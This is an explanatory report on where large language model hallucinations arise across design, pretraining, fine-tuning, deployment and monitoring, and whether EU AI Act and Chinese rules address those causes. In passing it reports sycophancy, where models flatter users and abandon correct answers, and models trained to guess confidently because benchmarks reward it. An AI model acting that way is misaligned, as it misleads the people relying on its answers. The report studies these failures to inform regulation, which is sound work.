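# Lifecycle duties in AI regulation and the reliability of generative model outputs

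## Where unreliable answers come from, stage by stage

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to a question or an instruction. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek run on such models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents, write software and ask for advice. The replies read fluently whether or not they are right. Some are false, some add claims that are not in the document being discussed, and some lean toward what the user already believes.

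Lawmakers in the European Union, China and the United States have responded by imposing duties on the companies that build these models and the organisations that use them. Many of these duties apply at a particular stage of a model's life. For example, a company may have to document its training data, test the model before release or monitor it afterwards. Such a duty can make answers more reliable only if it addresses a cause of unreliability, and the causes differ considerably between stages.

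### What counts as unreliable

An answer is unreliable when it is false, when the source supplied with the question does not support it, or when it is skewed to agree with the user.

The most familiar unreliable answers are false ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, university and year, and none got the title or year right. An answer can also be unsupported, as when a model summarises a contract and mentions a notice period that appears nowhere in it. The statement could be true if the period happens to match local law, but it would still mislead anyone relying on the summary to learn what the contract contains. "Hallucination" covers both false and unsupported answers when they sound plausible and confident. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree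 with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, as when a user objects to a correct sum and the model apologises and gives a wrong one.

The choice of words matters more in law than in engineering. In *Regulating Hallucination Risks in Large Language Models Across Their Lifecycle*, a Glasgow law thesis comparing the EU and China, Xu (2026) considers the alternatives "confabulation", "bullshit" and "careless speech" but keeps "hallucination". Xu argues that the definition partly determines what a rule covers. A vague definition gives regulators nothing specific to regulate, while a narrow one misses errors that later models will make.

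### Five stages and the people who act at them

There is no agreed way to divide a model's lifecycle into stages. Xu found schemes with from three stages to nineteen steps and settled on five stages: design, pretraining, fine-tuning, deployment, and monitoring with later updates.

At the design stage, the developer decides what the model is for, how it is built and what its training should optimise. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, the model learns from an enormous body of data to predict text. Fine-tuning is further training, on a much smaller scale, that teaches the model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The developer, which EU law usually calls the provider, does all of this. A company that tunes another firm's model is also a developer for that part of the work.

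Deployment involves a deployer and users as well as the developer. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or service, such as a hospital that drafts patient notes with one. The deployer chooses the task, writes the standing instructions and connects the system to documents. The user then types a question, and its wording affects the answer. The developer and deployer share responsibility for monitoring, and they depend on users to report what went wrong.

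### Design

The standard training objective rewards a model for assigning high probability to the word that comes next in a piece of text. It does not measure whether the finished sentence is true, so a false sentence that resembles the training text can score as well as a true one.

A developer can design a system to reduce unreliable answers. One way is retrieval, which fetches documents while the model is answering so that it can draw on them. Another is a fallback for questions beyond the model's competence. The simplest fallback is abstention, where the model outputs "I don't know" instead of guessing. Xu treats the absence of either as a design-level cause of hallucination, along with a failure to define the model's intended domain. A general-purpose model with no such limits will answer a specialised medical question in the same confident tone it uses to name the capital of France.

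### Pretraining

Some errors come from the training data. Web text contains mistakes, rumours, old news and fiction, and a model trained on it reproduces some of these. Researchers have confirmed this by deliberately contaminating training data. The data is also incomplete. Copyright and privacy law keep some material out, and a mostly English dataset contains little of what people have written only in other languages.

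Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining produces a model that generates falsehoods even when the training data contains none, so copying cannot be the only cause. Their proof relates generating true statements to the apparently easier task of recognising them.

The plausible statements a model might produce fall into two sets, V for valid statements and E for errors. The base model, which is the model after pretraining, gives each statement some probability. Its error rate is the total probability it gives to E.

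In the paper's "Is-It-Valid" sorting task, half of the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used to sort them by labeling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise.

This sorter can fail by accepting an error. Every error it accepts carries more than 1/|E| of the model's probability, so a sorter that accepts 30% of all possible errors must come from a model that puts more than 30% of its output on errors. The sorter can also fail by rejecting something valid. If it rejects a lot, then a good part of the training text lies below the threshold, and a well-calibrated model will produce below-threshold statements about equally often in its own output. Valid statements can account for only a little of that output,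 at most |V|/|E|, because each of them holds no more than 1/|E|. Errors account for the rest. Adding up the two kinds of failure gives the bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The 2 appears because each kind of item makes up only half of the sorting task. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often training text falls above the threshold and how often the model's own output does. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if simply scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, further training would make that change.

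So a well-calibrated base model must generate errors wherever true and false statements are hard to tell apart, and for some facts it is impossible. Birthdays are the paper's example. No pattern links a person to a date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the data, but an obscure person's may appear once, in an obituary, and many others never appear.

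The authors use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. So if a corpus mentions many birthdays only once, there are probably many more that it never mentions. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The "about" stands for correction terms. One of them is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, which shrinks as the number N of training examples grows. With a million examples, it lowers the bound by about 12 percentage points, which leaves a rather weak guarantee. With a hundred million, it lowers the bound by about 1.5 points. The authors also show that a calibrated model can reduce its error rate to roughly the singleton share, so for this kind of fact the estimate is close to the best such a model can do.

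Base models also make errors that are unrelated to missing facts. Asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives text in chunks of several letters, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, without direct access to the spelling, so more data about the alphabet would have been the wrong remedy. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to work through problems in writing before answering, spells the word out and reaches the correct answer, 1.

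Models also make errors when they have the relevant facts. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many recommend walking, because short distances go with walking in nearly all the text they have seen. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading model families on 500 everyday questions with similar traps, and they got between 3.6% and 36.4% wrong. A companion test of 2,925 questions described one of two similar scientists and included a fact that ruled out the other. Error rates ran from 2.5% to 37%, and many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the same facts separately. The paper's formal account, in which a frequent association outweighs a rare but relevant one, makes the strong assumption that the prompt does little to shift the balance between the two. The test results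 do not depend on this assumption, and they suggest that filling gaps in the training data would not eliminate all hallucinations.

### Fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune models to teach them about a new product, a company's procedures or recent events. For years researchers suspected that this was risky, because a model trained to state facts it has no basis for may learn to make baseless statements in general.

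Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this suspicion in a controlled experiment on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They first checked which factual questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", the model could already answer. They asked each question with ten different prompts and collected the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled answers for each prompt. If none of these answers was correct, they classified the fact as Unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts and tested each copy on separate questions.

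The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and the harm came late in training. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, a copy trained only on Unknown facts answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly. After 50 passes, when it had memorised the whole dataset, it answered 25.8% correctly. The score of a copy trained on facts the model had already half known fell only from 43.6% to 43.2%. Learning new facts damaged the model's knowledge of old ones. On questions that the original model had reliably got right, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% at the end.

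Two years later Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt the experiment on open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on facts that the model already had and that were not in the tuning data peaked at 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as training added new facts. It stayed level when they left the new facts out. To find out why, they taught the model invented facts about invented places. Places with city-like names, such as "Bergadena", damaged its answers about real cities, while places labelled with random strings did almost no damage, even with a million facts. New facts therefore seem to disturb old ones that the model represents in a similar way. The results count against the explanations that the model runs out of capacity or learns a general habit of making up answers.

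The same paper offers a repair called self-distillation, in which training penalises the model for drifting from the answers an earlier version of itself would have given. With this penalty, the loss fell from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On ordinary instruction data, where facts are only incidental, the loss fell from 7.4 points to 1.7. These models are small by the standards of 2026, and results on the largest ones may differ, but in this case at least, a developer has a known cause and a remedy that needs few extra resources.

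Grading is harder to fix because it involves the whole industry. Developers tune models with an eye to benchmarks, the public tests that companies and customers use to compare models. Most benchmarks mark answers only as right or wrong. If a model's best guess has a 60% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and answering "I don't know" earns none. Even a guess with a 5% chance scores better on average than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the 60% guess earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so abstaining scores better.

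| Chance that the guess is right | Wrong answer costs 0 | Costs 1 | Costs 3 | Costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

The table gives the average score from guessing, compared with zero for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t. A threshold of 75% gives the penalty of 3. They want the test instructions to state the threshold, since a model can't weigh a risk of unknown size. They also want this scoring used in the benchmarks that companies already compete on. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. They think a separate hallucination test does little good as long as, on all the other benchmarks,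 a model that always guesses outscores an equally capable one that abstains when unsure.

Training on human preferences adds another distortion, because it can reward an answer for pleasing the rater, and sycophancy is one result.

### Deployment and monitoring

A model with known weaknesses can still do well in the right job, so much depends on how the deployer uses it. A deployer may use a general model for legal or medical questions that its developer never tested. Commercial pressure also tends to discourage deployers from letting the model decline to answer, since a help desk that often replies "I don't know" looks broken.

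Users also introduce errors. If someone asks why a court overturned a ruling that still stands, a model will usually accept the false premise and invent a reason. Vague questions cause similar errors, because the model fills in missing details where a human adviser would ask about them.

Retrieval helps with both problems, but it can also fail. The search may return an outdated page or one on a related topic, and the model may misread a good page. When the search finds nothing useful, a model tuned with answers marked only right or wrong still has an incentive to guess.

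*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten small models just before they produced the first word of a response. The test questions included reading passages that lacked the answer and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. The researchers compared how strongly each model favored the likeliest opening of an answer and the likeliest opening of an "I don't know". The margin between the two separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance in every model, so the models contained information about the missing answer. They still leaned toward answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions (range 11% to 41%). The researchers traced the decision to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. Those that push toward answering act early, while those that push toward abstaining act later and often too weakly. A small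 add-on program that reads the same components made the right choice 12 percentage points more often than the models did unaided. This suggests that part of the problem in these models is a failure to use information they already contain.

After release, many errors go unnoticed. Users easily spot an insult or a dangerous instruction and are quick to complain, but a wrong date in a confidently worded paragraph usually passes because the people who asked did not know the answer. Xu adds that even a reported error can take a long time to trace to its cause, and that developers release new versions faster than they can trace errors.

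One way around this is to test a model on things the tester knows firsthand. Monperrus (2026) used his own biography to check 29 models. Several frontier models, including the GPT-5 family, made nothing up. A strong model acting as judge also identified known hallucinations accurately (an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect), which suggests that developers need not wait for users to complain. But the judging required a correct biography to start from, and no one has prepared correct answers to most of the questions people ask chatbots.

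### Is hallucination inevitable?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no amount of data or engineering can get rid of hallucination. Their main proof uses diagonalization, a method from Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. They put all possible models in one numbered list and all possible questions in another, then define an answer key that disagrees with model 1 on question 1, with model 2 on question 2, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. In a further theorem, they extend this to infinitely many questions per model. The numbering scheme they printed guarantees only one error for each model, but listing every model infinitely many times fixes the proof.

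They also argue from the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. If a model failed on only finitely many cases, adding a lookup table for those cases would produce such an algorithm, so every model must fail on infinitely many. Their last argument is that there are far more possible bodies of fact than a model of fixed size can encode, so some facts must come out distorted.

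Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their almost trivial counterexample is a system that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else.

Both sides can be right, because they disagree about what abstention counts as. The diagonal answer key contradicts whatever the model outputs, including "I don't know". The halting theorem allows a model only two outputs, yes and no. These proofs establish that no model can answer every question correctly, which is a much weaker claim than that every model must state falsehoods. Mohsin and colleagues in effect grant the distinction when they write that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness". The diagonal proof is also remote from practice, since its answer key is constructed to defeat the models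 and it gives no estimate of how often they err on real questions. The birthday bound is closer to ordinary use, but it applies to a calibrated base model, which developers then train further.

But abstention makes the database with a calculator useless for most of what people want from a chatbot. By the bound above, a model that avoids errors on hard-to-distinguish facts has to give up the calibration that pretraining produces. It also has to abstain selectively, which requires some way of telling its good answers from its bad ones.

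### Training a model to abstain

The size of the drawback depends on the model. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" an adjustable amount. With that amount set at 0.3, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 65%.

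The larger model, Qwen-3-4B, initially answered 67.5% of questions correctly and 32.5% incorrectly. After training, it answered 48% correctly and 10.3% incorrectly, and abstained on 41%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 67.5% to about 82%, but its correct answers fell by almost 20 percentage points as its wrong answers fell by 22. That tradeoff might be worthwhile in a pharmacy, but probably isn't where wrong answers do little harm.

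The smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstained on every question at the same setting. It had been right 47% of the time, so answering everything would earn slightly less than zero on average, while abstaining on everything earned 0.3. Always abstaining was therefore the best option under this scoring for a model that could not tell which of its answers were right. When abstaining carried a small penalty instead of a reward, the model behaved much as before, abstaining on 7% of questions and getting as many wrong as right.

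On free-form mathematics problems, the Granite model almost never answered "I don't know" to begin with, so the training had few if any abstentions to reward, and the model continued never to abstain. The researchers therefore first tuned it on examples in which 30% of the answers, chosen at random, were "I don't know". Wrong answers then fell from 50% to 26%, and right ones from 50% to 35%. All these tests used only about 100 questions each, so differences of a few points mean little, but the larger shifts are too big to be noise.

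### Error rates in late 2026

The most useful public figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark that already penalises wrong answers. It tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and does not penalise abstaining, so 100 is perfect and 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

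In December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, leads with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% wrong and gave no full answer to the remaining 9%. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. By September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 44. The current version has dropped the questions that had become too easy, so these scores, if anything, understate the rise since September.

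The benchmark also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. For Claude Fable 5.2 the rate is roughly 57% (12 out of 21), although only one answer in eight is wrong. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%, and give a wrong answer to fewer than 4 questions in 100. But they also answer fewer questions correctly, at most about 65%, given that rate and a net score below Claude's. A deployer choosing between these models is deciding how many unanswered questions to accept in exchange for fewer mistakes. A model that can answer very few questions correctly can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third lowest, at 8%.

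Developers' own figures are harder to interpret. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement page and found that the figures changed to 2% and 9.4% within hours, then later returned to the original values. OpenAI attributed such changes to noise between test runs and to corrections. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised the more basic problem that the technical document published with the model barely describes the hallucination test and does not even give the number of questions.

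## How to test whether a legal duty reaches a cause

Many duties in AI laws sound relevant to these errors, such as using good data and keeping a person in control. Whether a duty makes answers more reliable depends on what a company must do to comply, and on whether doing it affects any of the causes of the errors. Xu tried to connect duties to causes by looking for the EU and Chinese rules that apply at each of the five stages from design to monitoring.

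### Xu's map of the rules

Xu's main source for the EU is the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a single law that covers most AI systems sold or used there. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, meaning those used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Separate, lighter duties apply to general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots. For China, the main text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued in July 2023 for services offered to the public.

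Xu finds EU rules for every stage. Requirements on data quality apply to pretraining, for instance, and duties to correct faulty systems apply to monitoring. The Act also divides the work among providers, deployers, importers and distributors, which Xu considers a strength because someone is responsible at each step. In China, providers have some duties when sourcing and annotating training data, but most of the Interim Measures treat the model as a finished product that already has users. Xu concludes that China's rules apply mostly to the later stages and recommends clear duties for the earlier ones too.

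Neither jurisdiction has a rule specifically about hallucination. Both treat it as one of many possible failings under broad headings like accuracy, transparency and misinformation, and neither sets an acceptable error rate. The EU requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify a number. Xu wants lawmakers to define the harms of hallucination, set ways of measuring it and require more accuracy where mistakes are more dangerous, while leaving room for creative work, where invention may be intended.

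The thesis is inconsistent about how far China regulates design. Xu writes in the abstract that China "focuses more on the design, monitoring, and iteration stages", but in the third chapter finds no explicit provision on transparency in design and calls the earlier stages "comparatively underregulated". The chapter is more reliable because it goes through the articles one at a time.

Part of the confusion may come from Article 4(2) of the Interim Measures, which mentions algorithm design, the choice of training data and two later steps. Xu cites it as evidence of which stages Chinese law covers, but the duty it imposes is to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, sex and age. A developer could comply at all four steps and still release a model that invents court cases.

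### Three articles checked against the Act

The EU half of the map has the same weakness. Under monitoring, for example, Xu lists a recital (an explanatory paragraph without legal force) about the ban on social scoring. Social scoring means ranking people by their behaviour, which has no connection with whether a chatbot's answers are true. Three of Xu's other readings matter more, because much of the argument depends on the articles they concern.

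Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers can understand the output and use it properly, and to supply instructions. In discussing design, Xu writes that the article requires deployers to ensure transparency, but describes it correctly later in the same section. The European Commission's *Article 13* page is headed "Transparency and provision of information to deployers". The EU has been amending the Act since Xu wrote, and the European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on a package of changes, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June. In the version of 27 July 2026, deployers still receive the information. The error matters because a hospital that buys a system can't redesign it, so placing the duty on the hospital would require something that only the developer can do.

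Xu also writes that Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to make their outputs as trustworthy as possible, but the article contains no such duty. It deals mostly with documents. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, lists two accompanying annexes, one on the technical documentation that providers must draw up and one on the information they must give to companies building on their models. A provider whose model got half its answers wrong could comply by documenting the model properly. Xu may have been working partly from an old numbering, since another chapter cites Article 53 as the provision on regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems), which it was in the 2021 draft.

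This misreading has the largest consequences of the three. Most everyday uses of a chatbot are not high-risk, and Article 53 imposes no duty on outputs, so the Act's accuracy requirement does not apply to those uses. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a general-purpose model has to meet the requirement only when someone uses it in a high-risk area, although people also rely on such models for health questions and summaries of legal documents.

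Xu relies on Article 14, on human oversight, as a legal basis for supervising fine-tuning. But Article 14 concerns people overseeing a high-risk system in use, such as a benefits officer who can overrule its recommendation. Xu describes it in nearly those terms two paragraphs earlier. Providers must design the system to allow such oversight, but the article gives no one authority over which answers the developer rewards during tuning.

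Without Article 14, the only EU rule on Xu's list for fine-tuning is Article 60, which concerns testing high-risk systems in real conditions. The EU's reported coverage of the whole lifecycle therefore has a gap at the stage where developers teach models to guess and to flatter. Other rules in the Act may still affect fine-tuning indirectly, but the map does not show how.

Even a correct map would not show that the rules work. Xu judges their effect partly by collecting improvements that companies and researchers have made, such as a retrieval method for a Chinese medical model that reportedly reduced clinically incorrect hallucinations by 35%. Researchers have good reasons to build such a method whether or not a law applies to them. To credit the law, we would need some idea of what they would have done without it.

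### Five questions and four verdicts

It works better to start from a particular unreliable answer and ask whether a duty could have made a difference to it. Five questions help:

1. Which cause does the duty address?
2. Can the party it binds change that cause?
3. Does it demand a result, a process, a document or a notice?
4. Can an outsider verify compliance?
5. Would compliance have changed the output?

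The cause has to be specific, because one wrong answer can have several. A model may give a false birthday both because the true one was rare in its training data and because its developer rewarded guessing. A duty to clean the data would not change the reward. Only the work that the duty requires counts, so a preamble about trustworthy AI is not enough.

Asking who can change the cause catches mistakes like the one about Article 13. A deployer can change the setup around a model but not what the model learned in pretraining. A developer can retrain the model but often does not know what a particular hospital uses it for.

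A legal duty can require a result, a process, a document or a notice, listed here roughly from the strongest influence on the output to the weakest. A duty to achieve a result might allow at most 5 wrong answers in 100 on a specified test and leave the method to the developer. A duty to follow a process, such as testing before release, requires work but not success. A duty to document requires the company to record what it did, and a duty to give notice requires it to inform users. However, requiring a badly chosen result can be worse than requiring a sensible process. For example, a developer could meet the limit of 5 wrong answers with a model that refuses every question.

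According to Xu, regulators in the EU and China rely heavily on documents that companies write about themselves and may lack the expertise to check them, and China publishes little about what its reviews find. Xu suggests using independent verifiers. A duty that no outsider can check may still influence a conscientious company, so the lack of outside checks makes it less certain that the duty reaches the cause but doesn't rule it out.

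The last question requires comparing what the developer does under the duty with what it would have done anyway. If a developer already runs a test, a duty to run it changes nothing for that developer, though it may for a competitor. The comparison also has to be in terms of probability, because models usually generate text with some randomness, and the same question can produce a right answer one day and a wrong one the next.

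The answers lead to one of four verdicts:

- A duty acts on the cause if compliance would have made the unreliable answer less likely.
- It limits the harm if the answer would have been the same but fewer people would have relied on it, or someone would have corrected it or compensated the victim.
- It only creates a record if the answer and its consequences would have been the same, but a regulator, court or researcher would have had information to use later.
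- It does not apply if it does not cover the system, the company or the use in question.

If a duty has more than one of these effects, the verdict is the first one on the list that fits. Each verdict covers only one duty and one kind of error, and it can also depend on how the model is used. For example, the EU's accuracy requirement may act on the cause when a model screens job applicants, but it does not apply when the same model helps someone plan a holiday.

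### A fabricated citation under three duties

Suppose a lawyer asks a general-purpose chatbot for a precedent, and it produces the name, court and year of a case that never took place. The lawyer puts the case in a brief. Several causes probably contributed. The names and dates of court cases are arbitrary facts, like birthdays, and many appear only rarely in training data. The developer's tuning rewarded the model for guessing over saying "I don't know". The company running the chatbot had not connected it to a database of judgments.

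Suppose three duties are in force, all invented for this example. The operator must label the chatbot's text as AI-generated. The developer must document the training data. The developer must also test how often the model abstains when it lacks the answer, and publish the rates.

| | Label AI text | Document training data | Test and publish abstention rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause addressed | None | Gaps in the data, indirectly | Tuning that rewards guessing |
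| Can the party change it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What it demands | A notice | A document | A process and a document |
| Can an outsider verify it? | Yes, by looking | Only in part | Yes, with the questions and access to the model |
| Would the output have changed? | No | No | Probably, in some cases |
| Verdict | Limits the harm, slightly | Only creates a record | Acts on the cause |

The label does little here because the lawyer already knew that the text came from a chatbot. It might have alerted the judge, but a label on a chat screen is not carried over when the lawyer copies the citation into a brief. Li and colleagues criticize real warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which they think protect the company more than they help the user. A warning that appears with every answer also doesn't help users decide which answers to check. A specific warning, such as "no matching case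 found", would be much more useful, but the operator would have to look the case up first and could then withhold the citation instead.

Documenting the data would not have prevented the error either. Errors of this kind can arise even from flawless data, as Kalai and colleagues proved, and a list of sources would hardly reveal that one obscure judgment was missing. An investigator could later learn from the document that the developer had collected very few judgments from that court. Documenting the data might also lead the developer to notice the shortage and fill it, in which case the duty would have acted on a cause. Showing that this happens would require evidence, and the duty itself requires only the document.

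The verdict on abstention rates is less certain than it looks in the table. The developer could run the test, publish a terrible result and release the model unchanged. Publication has an effect only if customers or regulators care about the number. There is some reason to think they would, since public benchmarks already influence how developers tune their models.

The duty would have to cover more than the abstention rate, which is easy to improve on its own. The small Granite model, for example, abstained on every medical question. The developer would also have to publish the shares of right and wrong answers, and use test questions that resemble what lawyers ask. Even then, a lower overall rate of invented answers would not guarantee that this lawyer got an "I don't know".

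### The accuracy paradox

All this assumes that fewer wrong answers are an improvement. Li and colleagues, who are legal scholars, dispute that this is always true. They use the term "accuracy paradox" for cases in which efforts to reduce hallucination by raising accuracy make existing harms worse or create new ones. They object to regulators treating accuracy as a sufficient goal, not to developers improving it.

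Li and colleagues argue that as a model's measured accuracy rises, users come to expect each answer to be right and check less. The remaining errors then do more damage, especially in law and medicine. They cite research by Lee and colleagues, which found that office workers with more confidence in AI tools put less critical thought into their work.

Whether this outweighs the gain in accuracy depends on how many errors people were catching before. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of answers wrong and careful lawyers catch nine in ten of those errors, so 1% of its answers mislead them. A new model gets only 2% wrong, but if the lawyers relax and catch just four in ten errors, 1.2% of its answers mislead them, slightly more than before. Users who caught only three in ten of the old model's errors were misled by 7% of its answers. The new model would mislead them at most 2% of the time, even if they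 checked nothing. The paradox can arise only if the new error rate is higher than the share of the old model's answers that were wrong and went undetected. It is therefore a concern for experts who check their sources carefully, but much less so for the general public.

The other part concerns the range of views. Many questions in politics, history and ethics have no agreed answer. Li and colleagues expect that if regulators punish inaccuracy, developers will train models to give safe, mainstream replies, so millions of people will receive the same view and take it for a consensus. They cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser with 293 writers, in which stories written with AI assistance were more alike than those written without it.

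The evidence for this second part is weaker. The experiment compared writing with and without AI, not with more and less accurate models. It suggests that chatbots can make people's work more uniform, but not that accuracy rules would add to the effect. Li and colleagues themselves say the EU's accuracy requirement does not cover most uses of chatbots, so there has been little chance to observe what such rules do.

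The five questions can accommodate some of these concerns. Sycophancy already counts as a form of unreliability, and Li and colleagues also trace it largely to training with human feedback. Raising a model's score on a set of factual questions may not reduce sycophancy, because nobody disputes the model's answers during the test. A regulator could instead act on the cause by requiring the developer to measure how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and to keep that rate below a limit.

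Uncertainty is also measurable. If a model gives its answers a confidence of 70%, about 70% of them should be right. A duty to test and meet this standard would address misplaced trust more directly than a general disclaimer, because users could focus their checking on low-confidence answers. Li and colleagues recommend something similar, along with abstention and visible reasoning that users can question.

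The test does not cover the narrowing of views, because it starts from one unreliable answer. When views narrow, every answer may be true, properly supported and free of flattery, and the harm appears only when many people get similar answers. The test also misses the loss of skill among people who rely on a model to think for them. For a verdict of "acts on the cause", it traces a duty's effects only as far as the answer, so it can give that verdict to a duty that leaves careful users worse off, like the lawyers who stopped checking.

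## EU duties on general-purpose models: documenting design and training

The EU's duties on general-purpose models apply at the design and training stages, where several causes of unreliable answers arise. They bind the developer whether customers use the model for homework or hospital notes. Most of the duties concern documentation, so they will make answers more reliable mainly if someone acts on the documents or if writing them changes what the developer does.

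### Four duties and an exemption for open models

The threshold for being covered is fairly low. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page then requires the provider to:

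- keep technical documentation on the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations"
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

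*Annex XI* sets the minimum content of the technical documentation. In the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, this content includes the main design choices, the reasons for them and "what the model is designed to optimise for". That last item would include right-or-wrong scoring, one of the main causes of guessing. The documentation must also cover the origin of the data, how the developer cleaned and filtered it, and any measures to detect unsuitable sources.

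Companies that build on the model get less information. The European Commission's *Annex XII* covers the model's intended tasks, the size and format of its inputs and outputs, the software it works with, and the type, origin and curation of its data, but not its optimisation target.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the model and if they publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the architecture and information on usage. The copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory. The exemption makes some sense because anyone can test such a model thoroughly, but the weights do not reveal how the developer filtered the training data or scored answers of "I don't know" during training. The exemption does not cover open models that pose a systemic risk, whose developers have extra duties.

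### The documentation form

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply. According to its transparency chapter, companies that build on a model need to understand it well, both to integrate it and to meet their own legal duties. A company that changes a model enough to become the provider of the new version has to document only the change.

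Signatories to the Code of Practice have to complete a standard form before they put a model on the EU market and keep the form for at least ten years (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* shows whether each entry is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model.

The form recommends about 400 words on the training process and gives a sample answer. The sample describes an imaginary model that first learns to predict the next word and then trains on human preferences to become more useful. That description would fit almost any chatbot, and it leaves out whether the graders gave any credit for "I don't know", which a reader would need to know to judge how likely the model is to guess.

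The field on unsuitable data has a similar weakness. Its examples are illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent and personal data whose use would be unlawful. The list is open-ended, so a developer could also describe how it screens out false or outdated medical pages, but a developer that does no such screening need not say so.

The form has no field for error rates or other evaluation results, although Article 53 includes evaluation results in the technical documentation. A developer must state the energy used in training to two significant figures, if it can estimate the amount.

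The companies that build on a model also don't receive some of the most useful entries. They learn its intended uses and the general method of cleaning the data. Only the authorities receive the optimisation target, the reasons for design choices and the description of which subjects the data covers, although the form's first example of a subject is healthcare.

There is a good argument that the law requires more than this. Article 53 requires the information for these companies both to enable a good understanding of the model's limitations and to contain the items in Annex XII. Completing the list therefore isn't enough if the company still doesn't know how often the model invents facts. But the same article lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and a signatory can point to a completed form. Unless the Commission or a court takes the stricter view, completing the form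 will probably be enough in practice.

### Hallucination as a source of systemic risk

The Act has further duties for the most powerful models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the threshold for a general-purpose model. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that part of the Code wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered.

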